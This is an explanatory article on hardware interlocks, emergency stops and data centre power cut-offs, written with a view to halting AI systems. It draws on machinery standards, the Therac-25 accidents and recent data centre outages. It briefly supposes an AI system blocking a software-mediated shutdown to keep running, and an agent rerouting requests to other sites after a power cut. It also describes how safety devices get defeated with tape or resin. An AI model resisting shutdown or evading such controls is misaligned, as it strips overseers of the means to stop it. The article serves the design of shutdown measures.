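# Physical Safety Interlocks and Power Cut-Offs on AI Hardware, and Why Tampering with Them Matters

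## What are interlocks and power cut-offs, and where are they found in AI hardware?

An interlock is a device that lets a machine run, or lets a guard open, only while a set condition holds. A simple example is a switch on the door of an enclosure around a factory saw or robot arm. The machine can run only while the door is shut. When someone opens the door, the switch signals the control system to stop the blade or arm. In the usual design, a person has to restart the machine separately after shutting the door.

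A power cut-off is simpler than an interlock. It is a switch or breaker that removes electrical power from equipment, by hand or automatically. Both are common in the hardware that AI systems run on, from temperature sensors inside the chips to a red button on the wall of the data hall. Engineers install nearly all of them for ordinary reasons such as preventing fire and electric shock, but they also matter for AI safety. If people need to halt an AI system and cannot do it through software, they have to rely on the hardware, and tape over a sensor or resin in a switch could remove that option too. There appears to be no public record of such tampering with a cut-off in an AI data centre. The evidence about tampering comes from factory machinery, vehicles and secure electronics, and how far it applies to data centres is a matter of judgement.

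### Interlocks, stops, cut-offs and releases

The machinery industry has the most careful vocabulary for these devices, and much of it comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current standard on interlocks for guards, defines an interlock as a device whose purpose is to "prevent the operation of hazardous machine functions under specified conditions". The condition is usually an open guard. The device can be mechanical, electrical or of some other type, as long as it works without anybody having to notice the danger.

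A door switch alone is not always enough. A heavy blade keeps spinning for a while after its motor loses power, and someone can reach it before it stops. For such machines, designers add guard locking, a bolt or magnet that holds the door shut until the risk has passed. OSHAcademy's *Introduction to Machine Guarding*, a workplace training course, explains that nobody can then raise the guard while the machine runs or restart the machine while the guard is up. In the previous edition of the interlock standard, ISO (2013) distinguished guard locking that protects a person from guard locking that protects the process by preventing interruptions, though the same bolt can do either job. The difference matters when the process is a computation that has been running for weeks and that its owner wants to finish.

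An emergency stop is a control that a person operates to halt a dangerous machine quickly. ISO's standard for this function, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, that it be available at all times, and that it override every other function of the machine without interfering with fire suppression, the release of trapped people, or similar functions. ISO also asks for a design that lets a person decide whether to press the button without first having to think through the consequences. ISO does not allow an emergency stop to substitute for guards and interlocks, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 also treats it as a backup. This is sensible because an emergency stop only helps if somebody sees the trouble and reaches the button in time.

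An emergency stop halts a dangerous movement or process. Emergency switching off, or "emergency off", cuts the electrical supply to all or part of an installation because the danger is itself electrical, such as a shock. People often use the terms interchangeably, but Eaton's *What's the difference between emergency stop and emergency switching off?*, an explainer from a manufacturer of electrical equipment, separates them along the lines of the European standard EN 60204. Many emergency stops do end with the power off, but some equipment has to stay live for the stop to be safe. ISO gives brakes and magnetic chucks as examples. An electromagnetic chuck grips a workpiece only while current flows, so cutting the current at the wrong moment could throw the workpiece.

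The categories also overlap, since some devices are both interlocks and power cut-offs. The 2013 edition of the ISO standard used the term "power interlocking" for an interlock that interrupts the machine's energy supply directly, with no control system in between.

A safety release has a different job. It frees a lock, guard or brake when that is safe, or lets a person free it in an emergency. Guard locking makes releases necessary, since a lock that keeps people away from a running machine can also shut somebody in with it. ISO defined three:

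- An *escape release* lets a person inside the enclosure undo the lock by hand, without a tool, and get out.
- An *emergency release* lets a person outside undo the lock by hand, also without a tool, for instance to free someone or to fight a fire.
- An *auxiliary release* works from outside with a tool or a key, for the day when the lock itself fails. ISO noted that it is not suitable for escape or rescue.

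The 2024 edition keeps all three, under the heading of supplementary releases.

A machine can still be dangerous after its lock is opened in this way. Fortress Safety, a supplier of interlocks, notes that each of the three releases must trigger a stop command, but that the door then opens whether or not the machine has finished running down. Lewis, in *An in-depth look at the EN ISO 14119 standard*, adds that an escape release must act directly on the lock, work regardless of what the machine is doing, and be within reach only from the inside. He is rather sceptical of it because the machine keeps running until the trapped person gets to the door, and by then the accident has very likely happened. He prefers a key that the worker carries inside, without which nobody can restart the machine. He runs a company that sells such keys, but his point about the distance to the door still holds.

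The phrase "safety-release interlock" has no settled meaning in the AI literature. Going by the machinery standards, it would most naturally mean a guard lock fitted with one of these releases. But a writer could just as easily use it for a device that releases the machine to run once conditions are safe, which is close to the opposite. It is clearer to use "interlock" for a device that makes operation depend on a condition and "safety release" for one that frees a lock, guard or brake.

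### Where the devices sit

A current AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers little by little until its outputs improve. Training and using a model both require a huge amount of fairly simple arithmetic, and an accelerator is a chip specialised for that arithmetic. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. "Compute" refers both to this kind of hardware and to how much of it someone has. Cutting power to the accelerators stops whatever the model was doing on them, but it does not erase the weights from a storage drive or affect a copy in another building.

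Accelerators sit in servers, servers in racks, and racks in data halls, and each level has its own protective devices.

The chip has temperature sensors. If it gets too hot, its circuits slow down, and past a fixed limit they shut off. This thermal shutdown is automatic and protects the equipment. Some people in the industry also want chips to have an off-switch to stop AI models that behave deceptively. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*, reported that OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, wants safety considered at every level, starting with the chip itself.

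Many servers have a small switch under the lid. In some machines, opening the lid cuts the power, which protects technicians from live parts and fans. In many others, the switch only records that somebody opened the case, which protects the hardware and data as long as someone reads the record.

Racks have breakers, which open when the current exceeds what the wiring can safely carry, protecting the equipment and the building from fire. The loads are growing, and according to Gülen, Ho's reasons for a rethink included megawatt-scale racks. Racks that powerful need liquid cooling, and liquid-cooled racks often have leak sensors. Depending on the design, a sensor that detects a leak may sound an alarm, close a valve or cut the power, mainly to protect the electronics.

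A data hall may have an emergency power-off, typically a covered button near an exit that cuts power to the whole room. It protects people, especially staff at risk of electric shock and firefighters who are about to use water.

AI systems also run outside data centres, in machines that move. Industrial robots have a stop button to protect the people around them, and this is usually enough for an arm bolted to the floor behind a fence. Stopping a two-legged robot safely is harder. Synapticon's *POSITRON SAFETY AI*, a product page for a robot safety system, argues that a humanoid robot is always balancing, so shutting off its drives makes it fall over, in the worst case onto a person. The page is marketing, but the physics is not in dispute. Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if a fault or a loss of power leaves the machine in its safer state. A design that cuts power can be fail-safe for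 the fenced arm, provided that brakes hold the arm up, but not for a standing humanoid.

In a car with driver assistance, the interlock often uses a camera pointed at the driver or a sensor in the steering wheel. If the driver stops paying attention, the car gives a warning, and if that has no effect, the assistance may switch off or bring the car to a halt. Requiring the driver's attention protects people by preserving human control.

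The European Union has written the same idea into its machinery law, which applies from January 2027. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery, such as a self-driving warehouse truck, must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless that function is active. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically when no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

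Engineers designed most of the interlocks and power cut-offs in a data centre for purposes other than AI oversight. A breaker trips at the same current whether the accelerators behind it are training a dangerous model or rendering a film, and a thermal sensor responds only to heat. Using these devices to halt an AI system may work well, since a chip without power computes nothing, but they may not withstand interference from a person or an AI system with a reason to keep the machines running.

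### Safety, security and tampering

Engineers use *safety* to mean protection from accidents and *security* to mean protection from deliberate harm. The two can conflict. For example, a locked door to a data hall keeps intruders out, but staff inside must be able to push it open in a fire, so it needs something like an escape release.

Defeating a safety device means deliberately making it ineffective, whatever the motive, and it falls somewhere between the two fields. ISO defines defeat as any reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock so that people use the machine in a way the designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. ISO's examples of such objects include coins, string, wire and adhesive tape. Designers of guards therefore already plan for deliberate interference, but they expect it from an operator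 who finds the guard a nuisance and uses whatever is at hand. The definition does not cover an attacker with a laboratory and weeks to prepare.

The European Union's regulation goes further on security. Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Hardware that carries signals for access to safety-critical software must be adequately protected against "accidental or intentional corruption", and the machine must collect evidence when somebody intervenes in that hardware, legitimately or not. On a plain reading, the first requirement has a gap, because an owner or employee who disables a safeguard on the owner's machine is not obviously a third party.

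Designers who do expect an adversary have three broad approaches to tampering, which they often combine. *Tamper-resistant* designs make interference difficult, for example with hard casings or screws that common tools do not fit. *Tamper-evident* designs leave a visible or recorded trace, such as a torn seal or a log entry from the server lid switch. They prevent nothing by themselves and depend on an inspector to look at the seal or read the log. *Tamper-responsive* designs act when they detect interference. A security chip, for example, may erase its secret keys when someone breaks into its casing. The word "tamperproof" can be misleading, because someone with enough time, skill and equipment can get into almost anything.

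Resin and tape can be used to protect hardware or to disable its safety controls. Manufacturers pour resin over circuit boards to keep intruders away from the components, but resin around a button will jam it. Security tape shows that somebody has opened a box, while ordinary tape can hold down the switch that detects an open door.

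## How does an interlock stop a machine?

An interlock needs three parts to stop a machine: a sensor that detects the condition, logic that turns the sensor's signal into a decision to run or stop, and an element that removes the power. For a saw inside an enclosure, the sensor is the switch on the door. The logic may be just the wiring of that switch. Larger machines use a safety relay, a small unit that handles only safety signals, or a safety controller, a computer that does the same job for many signals at once. The part that removes the power is usually a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that an electromagnet holds closed.

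### The safety circuit

A small current, often at 24 volts, runs through the door switch to the contactor's electromagnet. While this current flows, the electromagnet holds the contactor's main contacts together, and the motor draws its much larger current through them. When someone opens the door, the switch interrupts the small current, the electromagnet releases, and a spring pushes the main contacts apart. The motor then has no power, whatever the machine's ordinary control program is doing.

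The machine can run only while current flows through the safety circuit. This makes the design fail-safe, because a broken wire, a loose terminal or a dead power supply interrupts the current just as an open door does, and the machine stops. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, which explains the American machinery standard NFPA 79, notes that a stop by immediate removal of power requires non-retentive relays. These return to "off" when they lose current, whereas a retentive relay stays in its last position.

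Engineers could also build the circuit the other way round, so that it carries no current in normal operation and needs current to trigger a stop. If a wire in this circuit broke, the machine would keep running, and nobody would discover the fault until someone pressed the button and the blade kept turning. The fail-safe circuit avoids this hidden failure but causes false stops, since every bad connection halts production. Designers of fire-suppression systems often prefer a circuit that needs current to trigger, because a loose wire should not flood a room with gas. They usually add a small monitoring current to detect breaks in the wiring.

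Fail-safe wiring gives no protection against faults that keep the current flowing. For example, switch contacts can weld together when an electric arc melts their surfaces. In an ordinary switch, only a spring pushes the contacts apart, and it may be too weak to break a weld. A switch with direct-opening contacts has rigid parts between the door and the contacts, so the force of the opening door breaks the weld. Emergency stop buttons work the same way, using the force of a person's hand. Neither works if tape or resin keeps the movement of the door or hand from reaching the contacts.

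### Two channels, monitoring and reset

The contactor's main contacts can also weld together, and no one pushes those apart by hand. Designers of more dangerous machines therefore use two channels: two contacts on the door, two sets of wires, and two contactors in series, so the motor's current has to pass through both. If one contactor sticks, the other still cuts the power.

When an interlock has two channels, one can hide the failure of the other. A machine with one welded contactor still stops normally, so the operators don't notice that they are now relying on a single channel. To catch such faults, the safety relay compares the signals from the two door contacts when the door opens. If only one has changed, the relay blocks any restart until someone has found the fault. Each contactor also has a small extra contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, which lets the relay detect whether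 the main contacts opened. Some relays also send continuous short test pulses down the wires to detect short circuits. The comparison of the door contacts, however, happens only when the door moves, so that part of the circuit can go a year without a test if nobody opens the door.

Closing the door completes the circuit again, but someone may still be inside the enclosure. A manual reset therefore requires a person to press a separate button, ideally from outside the danger zone with a clear view into it. The reset only makes the machine ready, and starting it takes another command. Many safety relays respond when the reset button is released, so a button stuck down cannot reset the circuit by itself.

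Standards limit how often these arrangements may fail dangerously. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, discusses these limits in a report by its study group on humanoid robots. For the most serious risks, the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 calls for Performance Level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard also allows an alternative, a hardware fault tolerance of one, which means that no single hardware fault can disable the safety function. IEEE notes that hourly rates suit random failures, and that the standards add separate measures against design errors.

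### What two channels are worth

A simple calculation shows how much a second channel adds. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that one channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the machine needs to stop. If two channels fail independently of each other, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Real channels are rarely so independent. They sit in the same hot cabinet, their contactors may come from the same faulty batch, and the same technician may have adjusted both wrongly. Engineers call failures with a shared origin common-cause failures, and often estimate them as a fraction of all failures. If 5% of a channel's failures strike both channels, the chance of losing both from a shared cause is

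0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000.

Independent double failures add only about 1 in a million to this, so the total is still about 1 in 20,000. The second channel makes the interlock about 20 times more reliable than a single channel, compared with 1,000 times by simple multiplication. A third channel would barely help if the shared causes affected all three. Making each channel ten times more reliable would bring the figure to about 1 in 200,000 if the 5% stayed the same, compared with 1 in 100 million if the channels failed independently.

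Suppose somebody wants the machine to keep running and finds one act that disables both channels. The interlock is then certain to fail the next time it is needed. The figure of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies, because it covered only wear and bad luck. A second channel that protects against random failures does not necessarily protect against deliberate tampering.

A second channel still gives some protection against deliberate tampering. Somebody who disables only one channel leaves a mismatch, which monitoring should detect the next time the door opens. Designers can also build the channels on different physical principles and put them in different places, so that one act is no longer enough to disable both. But the protection then depends on how many separate acts an intruder needs and whether anybody notices them, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

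### The Therac-25

Two channels also give little protection if both depend on the same program. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed its history from lawsuits and government files. Eleven of the machines were in use in the United States and Canada, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

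The machine treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with roughly 100 times as much current struck a metal target, and a filter evened out and greatly weakened the resulting X-rays. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The great danger was that the strong beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position and reach the patient without being spread or weakened.

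AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. The machine could work without its computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on the computer from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of these hardware safeguards. It kept some hardware protection, including an interlock system designed to remove power after a hardware fault. Three small switches still sensed the turntable's position, but they sent their signals to the computer, where the same software that ran the treatment determined whether the beam could come on.

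Leveson and Turner describe two accidents at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986, each of which killed a patient by radiation overdose. In both, the operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected it, but the software had already marked the data entry as complete. One part of the program moved the turntable to suit the corrected entry, while another left the beam at its X-ray settings, and nothing in the software appears to have checked that the two agreed. The machine then shut down with the message "Malfunction 54". In the first accident, its display showed a dose far below the prescription because the intense beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads over about a square centimetre,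 instead of the prescribed 180 rads over a much larger area.

The same software error existed in the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. He traced the trips to particular ways of editing the data, and then to the error that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the older machine the error was only a nuisance, because the independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on. Comparisons this direct are rare in accident research. The two machines differed in other ways too, but the explanation rests on how the circuits work rather than on a statistical pattern.

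A different error caused another accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. As Leveson and Turner explain, the program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. Each pass through a setup routine added one to the counter, but the counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable in a position meant only for using a lamp to align the patient. According to *Software Can Kill*, a University of Washington course page that quotes Leveson's later book, the patient had been prescribed 86 rads in total and died that April from complications of the overdose.

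After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty position switch but could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a turntable sensor independent of the computer, and in November the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent interlock. AECL did not fit one at the time, and all three deaths from overdose came later. Such an interlock would probably have prevented the death in Yakima, where the turntable was plainly in the wrong position.

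The claim of a 100,000-fold improvement has the same weakness as multiplying the failure probabilities of two independent channels. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL combined the small chance of a switch failure with the chances of failure for the other interlocks and left out the software, which mattered most but was hard to quantify. In its original safety analysis, from 1983, AECL had similarly put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification, and had explicitly excluded programming errors.

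In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for a hardware interlock on the turntable and asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatments until the company had corrected the machine. AECL's eventual changes included an independent turntable sensor and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too high. The later safety review, which Leveson and Turner describe in the sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, led to further interlocks that worked independently of the computer. They covered beam scanning and energy selection, two functions for which a code inspection had given little confidence in the software.

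Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a single cause. AECL investigated poorly, documented little and repeatedly told hospitals that overdoses were impossible. Still, they conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They recommend treating software as a single component and never making it solely responsible for safety. The Therac-25's software set up the beam, checked whether the setup was safe and reported the dose, so one error could create the hazard, keep the machine from stopping and mislead the operator.

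Nobody had sabotaged the Therac-25, and its software had no goals. An AI system could create the same dependence on software if the command to shut it down passes through software that the system runs or can change. A mistake, or a deliberate attempt by the system to keep running, could then block the stop. Adding a hardware switch does not necessarily remove this dependence. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years after the accidents, that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them. It is therefore useful to check whether a cut-off still works when every program on the machine is wrong.

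### When cutting the power is dangerous

The simplest way to be independent of software is to cut the power at once, but some machines are dangerous without power. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, gives them as follows:

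- *Category 0* stops the machine by removing power immediately.
- *Category 1* brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- *Category 2* brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

A category 0 stop does not need the control system, but the machine coasts until friction or a brake halts it. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine. The section *Protective stop and emergency stop* in ABB's manual for one of its robot controllers describes motors that brake the robot for about a second before the power goes off. A category 2 stop suits a pause in the work. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, says that it must not be used to shut a machine down in the event of danger.

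For a robot arm with brakes, either category 0 or category 1 can work. A category 0 stop would make a walking humanoid fall, and Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some models now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Makers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. In a category 1 stop, the robot might take a last step, crouch or sit down before the power goes off. In a category 2 stop, it stays upright only while its battery and balance controller keep working, and a misbehaving robot still has the power to move.

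Agility Robotics ran into this problem with Digit, its humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. *Built for the Real World* recounts that the company first had only a remote emergency stop, then added a safety controller outside the robot. If communication with that controller failed, Digit fell over. Stopping on a lost signal is the usual fail-safe rule, but here it created a new hazard. Agility then put a dedicated safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could halt in a controlled way before losing power. The company still did not consider this sufficient and has kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

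Safety standards do not yet adequately cover robots that need power to stay balanced. ISO (2025) published the current edition of its industrial robot standard in February 2025, but as IEEE explains, ISO's specialised robot standards are written for robots with a base that is fixed or stable without power. IEEE adds that locking a humanoid's joints before switching it off is not a reliable solution, because designers have to assume that the locked pose is unstable. It also found no established test for whether a balance system is good enough to count as a safety function. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and according to Mint, ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in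 a home.

IEEE has sketched a scale for how such robots might respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0, the robot immediately loses all power. At level 1, brakes absorb its energy. At level 2, it curls up. At level 3, it takes account of its surroundings and moves to a safe state. In one variant of level 3, the joints have enough reserve power to do this after the main supply has failed. A level 4 robot always moves so that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone nearby.

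All but the cruder responses at the bottom of the scale depend on working control software. Curling up takes coordinated movement at the moment of the stop. A level 4 robot could lose all power without warning and still fall harmlessly, but only if its software had been choosing safe poses until then. The humanoid therefore has the same problem as the Therac-25, because the software that has to bring it down gently may be what went wrong.

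Some in the industry want more intelligent stops. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety company FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may do more harm than the original hazard. He favours layered responses that suit the situation, such as slowing down or changing route. Amit Goel, a director at Nvidia, told Mint that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often and in more detail. Both companies sell this kind of technology, but they are right that a stop that ignores the situation can injure people. However, a stop that has to interpret the situation can also misinterpret it, and a fault or an attacker might reach the stop through any connection between the two "brains". Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found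 that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity.

A category 1 stop can limit the problem if a separate timer cuts the power whether or not the controlled part of the stop has succeeded. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from the documentation for an industrial motor drive, states that the controlled braking phase is itself "not safety-relevant", so nobody should rely on it for protection. On a humanoid, such a timer would give the balance software a second or two to lower the robot. If the software failed or resisted, the power would still go off and the robot would fall, so people would need to be out of its reach. Agility says its next model will work without barriers, but at a safe distance from people.

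## What happens when the power to an AI data centre is cut?

Engineers design large data centres to keep running when the grid fails, so disconnecting one from the grid usually stops nothing inside it, at least for a while. To halt the accelerators, someone has to cut the power closer to the chips, or cut off the grid supply, the batteries and the generators together.

### From the grid to the chip

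Electricity arrives at a large site at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage in steps. The power then goes through switchgear, a set of large breakers and switches that connects each part of the site to a source. Backup generators usually connect here. The power next passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries and the electronics that draw on them. Cables or metal bars carry it from the UPS to the racks. Power supplies in each rack or server convert the alternating current to direct current, and small regulators beside each accelerator lower the voltage to the roughly one volt that the chip uses.

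Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* estimates that Project Rainier, an Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana, draws about 751 megawatts (MW), and that the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 MW. A rack of accelerators draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, so even a rack at the top of that range uses only about one three-thousandth of the Indiana site's power.

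A breaker's position along this path determines what it stops. The table is based on a typical layout with the standard cabinet that Help Net Security describes, which holds four servers and 32 accelerators. Some newer racks hold more.

| Where the circuit opens | What loses power | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Nothing straight away | The whole site, on batteries and then generators |
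| Input to one UPS | Nothing straight away | The racks behind that UPS, until its batteries run down |
| Output of one UPS | The racks that depend on it alone | Racks with a second feed, and the rest of the site |
| Rack breakers | One rack, with 32 accelerators | Every other rack |
| Server power supplies | One server, with eight accelerators | The other servers in the rack |
| Regulator beside a chip | One accelerator | The rest of the server |

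Many racks have two power feeds from separate UPS units, so that maintenance or a fault on one does not interrupt the work. A person who wants to stop the rack therefore has to disconnect both feeds, whereas in a two-channel interlock either contactor can stop the machine.

The share of chips that lose power can also differ a lot from the share of the computation that stops. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work in step and exchange results every few seconds or faster. If one rack loses power, the others typically stall, and the run halts until software restarts it from its last saved state, perhaps with a spare rack. When a model is answering users' questions, the operator runs many copies side by side, so losing a rack removes a few copies while the others keep running.

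### Five minutes of battery

Suppose a data hall draws 100 MW and its batteries can carry that load for five minutes. The energy in the batteries is then

100 MW × 5/60 hours ≈ 8.3 megawatt-hours (MWh).

If somebody opens only the grid breaker, the hall keeps running because the batteries take over at once and the generators start. Generators commonly need less than a minute to start and accept load, so most of the batteries' 8.3 MWh is a margin for slow starts and second attempts. With fuel for a day, the generators could supply 2,400 MWh, or 288 times what the batteries hold.

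This assumes that the generators can carry the whole load. A company that can tolerate interruptions to its training runs may not want to pay for that much backup, and some of its accelerators would then stop when the batteries ran out. Some sites have their own power plants, so the grid may not be their main supply.

Without generators, the batteries can run the hall for five minutes at full load, and longer if the load falls. At 20 MW, the same 8.3 MWh lasts 25 minutes. Anyone relying on the batteries to run out by a certain time also needs to know how much power the hall will draw until then.

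On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia unexpectedly disconnected from the grid but kept running. According to PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast of the United States, this happened after a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. The first data centres to disconnect had been drawing 2,970 MW. The sudden loss of demand raised the grid's voltage, and a second wave of 1,099 MW then disconnected. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a PJM presentation, puts the total at approximately 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves, and calls it the largest load transfer in PJM's experience. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives roughly 3,000 MW. Even the lower total is about ten times the draw of the Abilene site.

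Inside the buildings, this was routine. An engineer who designs such systems explained in Power Magazine that a fast electronic switch operates within a fraction of an alternating-current cycle, the UPS begins to supply the load from its batteries, a signal goes out to start the generators, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in July 2024. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports that investigators spoke to the data centres' owners and confirmed that the sites had switched to backup power in response to the disturbance.

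The effects on the grid were less benign. Generators were still producing power for customers who had just stopped drawing it, which raises both frequency and voltage. NERC reports that in the 2024 event, the frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle, and that operators had to disconnect equipment that was holding the voltage up. Henry writes that after the 2026 event, existing control systems brought conditions back to normal, but more slowly than usual.

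A planned halt of many AI data centres at once would cause the same disturbance unless the shutdowns were staggered, because the grid loses the same load whether servers move to batteries or switch off. Switching everything back on too fast also causes trouble, so the return to normal consumption needs managing too, as Henry notes. NERC is now working on standards that would require large computing sites to stay connected through brief faults. These should make accidental disconnections rarer, but they would not require anyone to build a way of stopping the computers.

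### The emergency power-off

An emergency power-off has to cut the backup supplies as well as the grid. If the button only cut the supply to the UPS, the UPS would keep the racks live, as it does in any power failure, and firefighters using a hose would risk electric shock. The button therefore has to trip several breakers, including those on the UPS output and the batteries, and prevent the generators from restoring power. A button for a single room usually doesn't cut power to the rest of the building.

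Many of these breakers rely on a small coil that needs current to open them, so a loose wire can stop the button on the wall from working without anyone noticing. Finding this fault requires a test, and a full test cuts power to the hall. Technicians can instead block the breakers and check only that the signal arrives, but that leaves the last and most important step, the opening of the breakers, untested.

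A recent emergency cut did include the generators. At around 4:30 in the afternoon on 1 March 2026, objects struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and started a fire. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* quotes Amazon's statement that the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" while it fought the fire. Capacity's *AWS UAE data centre hit by flying debris amid regional attacks* (2026) links the damage to the Iranian missile and drone attacks on the country. About five hours after the impact, Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. The fire department was therefore able to shut down a large computing site and keep it off, but only with crews at the building. Who could legally order such a cut because of an AI system's behaviour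 is a separate question.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers emergency shut-offs in its catalogue of security controls for federal information systems, under the number PE-10. Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff* reproduces the current text, which gives an organisation three duties:

- The organisation must be able to shut off power to a system or its individual components in an emergency.
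- It must place the switches where authorised staff can easily reach them.
- It must protect the shut-off from unauthorised activation.

The organisation decides which systems the emergency shutoff control covers and where the switches go. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for American federal agencies, has a more specific version. As reproduced in Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*, it calls for labelled switches near more than one exit, with covers to prevent accidental use.

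An emergency power-off button should be easy to reach but hard to press by accident, and these aims conflict. A button beside every exit is easy to reach in smoke, but visitors, cleaners and delivery trolleys can also bump it. A hinged cover prevents most accidents and adds only one movement. A lock prevents more, but it could also stop a technician without the key from cutting the power while a colleague is receiving an electric shock. ISO requires that a single human action be enough to trigger an emergency stop on machinery, which shows how strongly safety engineers favour access. A data centre's owner has stronger reasons to favour protection, because a false stop costs so much.

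If a training run draws 100 MW and saves its progress once an hour, an accidental trip of the power cut-off at a random moment destroys, on average, half an hour of work, which used about 50 MWh of electricity. Restarting takes more time, and some components may fail when the power returns.

It is hard to say how often people press these buttons by mistake, because operators have little reason to publish their accidents. The rules offer only indirect evidence. An older version of PE-10 on the site of Open Security Architecture listed protection against "accidental or unauthorized activation" as an additional measure. The current text mentions only unauthorised activation, but FedRAMP's requirement for a cover also addresses accidents. The people who write these rules evidently consider accidental presses a real risk, but a requirement for covers doesn't show how often such accidents happen.

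PE-10 also explicitly addresses only one kind of interference. Its third duty concerns a person who turns the power off without permission. It does not mention a person who disables the switch, although the duty to provide a working shut-off implies that the switch must remain usable. A site could install cameras, covers and locks to prevent false stops and still have no way to detect a disconnected button. A disconnected button is a worse failure than a false stop for a firefighter or somebody trying to halt an AI system.

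### What a power cut leaves untouched

An accelerator's memory holds its contents only while it has power, so a cut erases the working copy of the model and any calculation in progress. The storage drives keep the model's weights and, during training, checkpoints, which are saved states from which the run can resume. When the power returns, the operator can load the weights again and carry on with little loss, unless somebody has secured or erased the drives.

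Cutting the power to one data centre does not affect copies of the model in other buildings. A company that serves a popular model keeps its weights at several sites to handle the traffic and to survive the loss of one site. If the weights are public or have been stolen, copies may also exist on machines that the company cannot identify.

Services can also move to other sites automatically. Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power supplies, and customers can run their programs in more than one. If a zone fails, software directs its traffic to the others. The attacks in the Gulf showed the limits of this protection. Customers reported outages in two zones of the UAE region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, and Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two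 Amazon data centres in the country and that debris damaged a third in Bahrain. A system that can survive the loss of one site may still fail when several go down together. To stop such a system by cutting power, someone would need to cut it at enough sites, at about the same time, before the software could replace the lost capacity elsewhere.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, makes the same point about AI systems. Companies could turn off individual servers, but very capable systems run across multiple computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". This is especially true of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The program that directs an agent often runs on an ordinary server and sends requests over a network to a model on accelerators elsewhere. Cutting power to those accelerators makes the requests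 fail, but the program may then send them to another site if it has access to the same model there.

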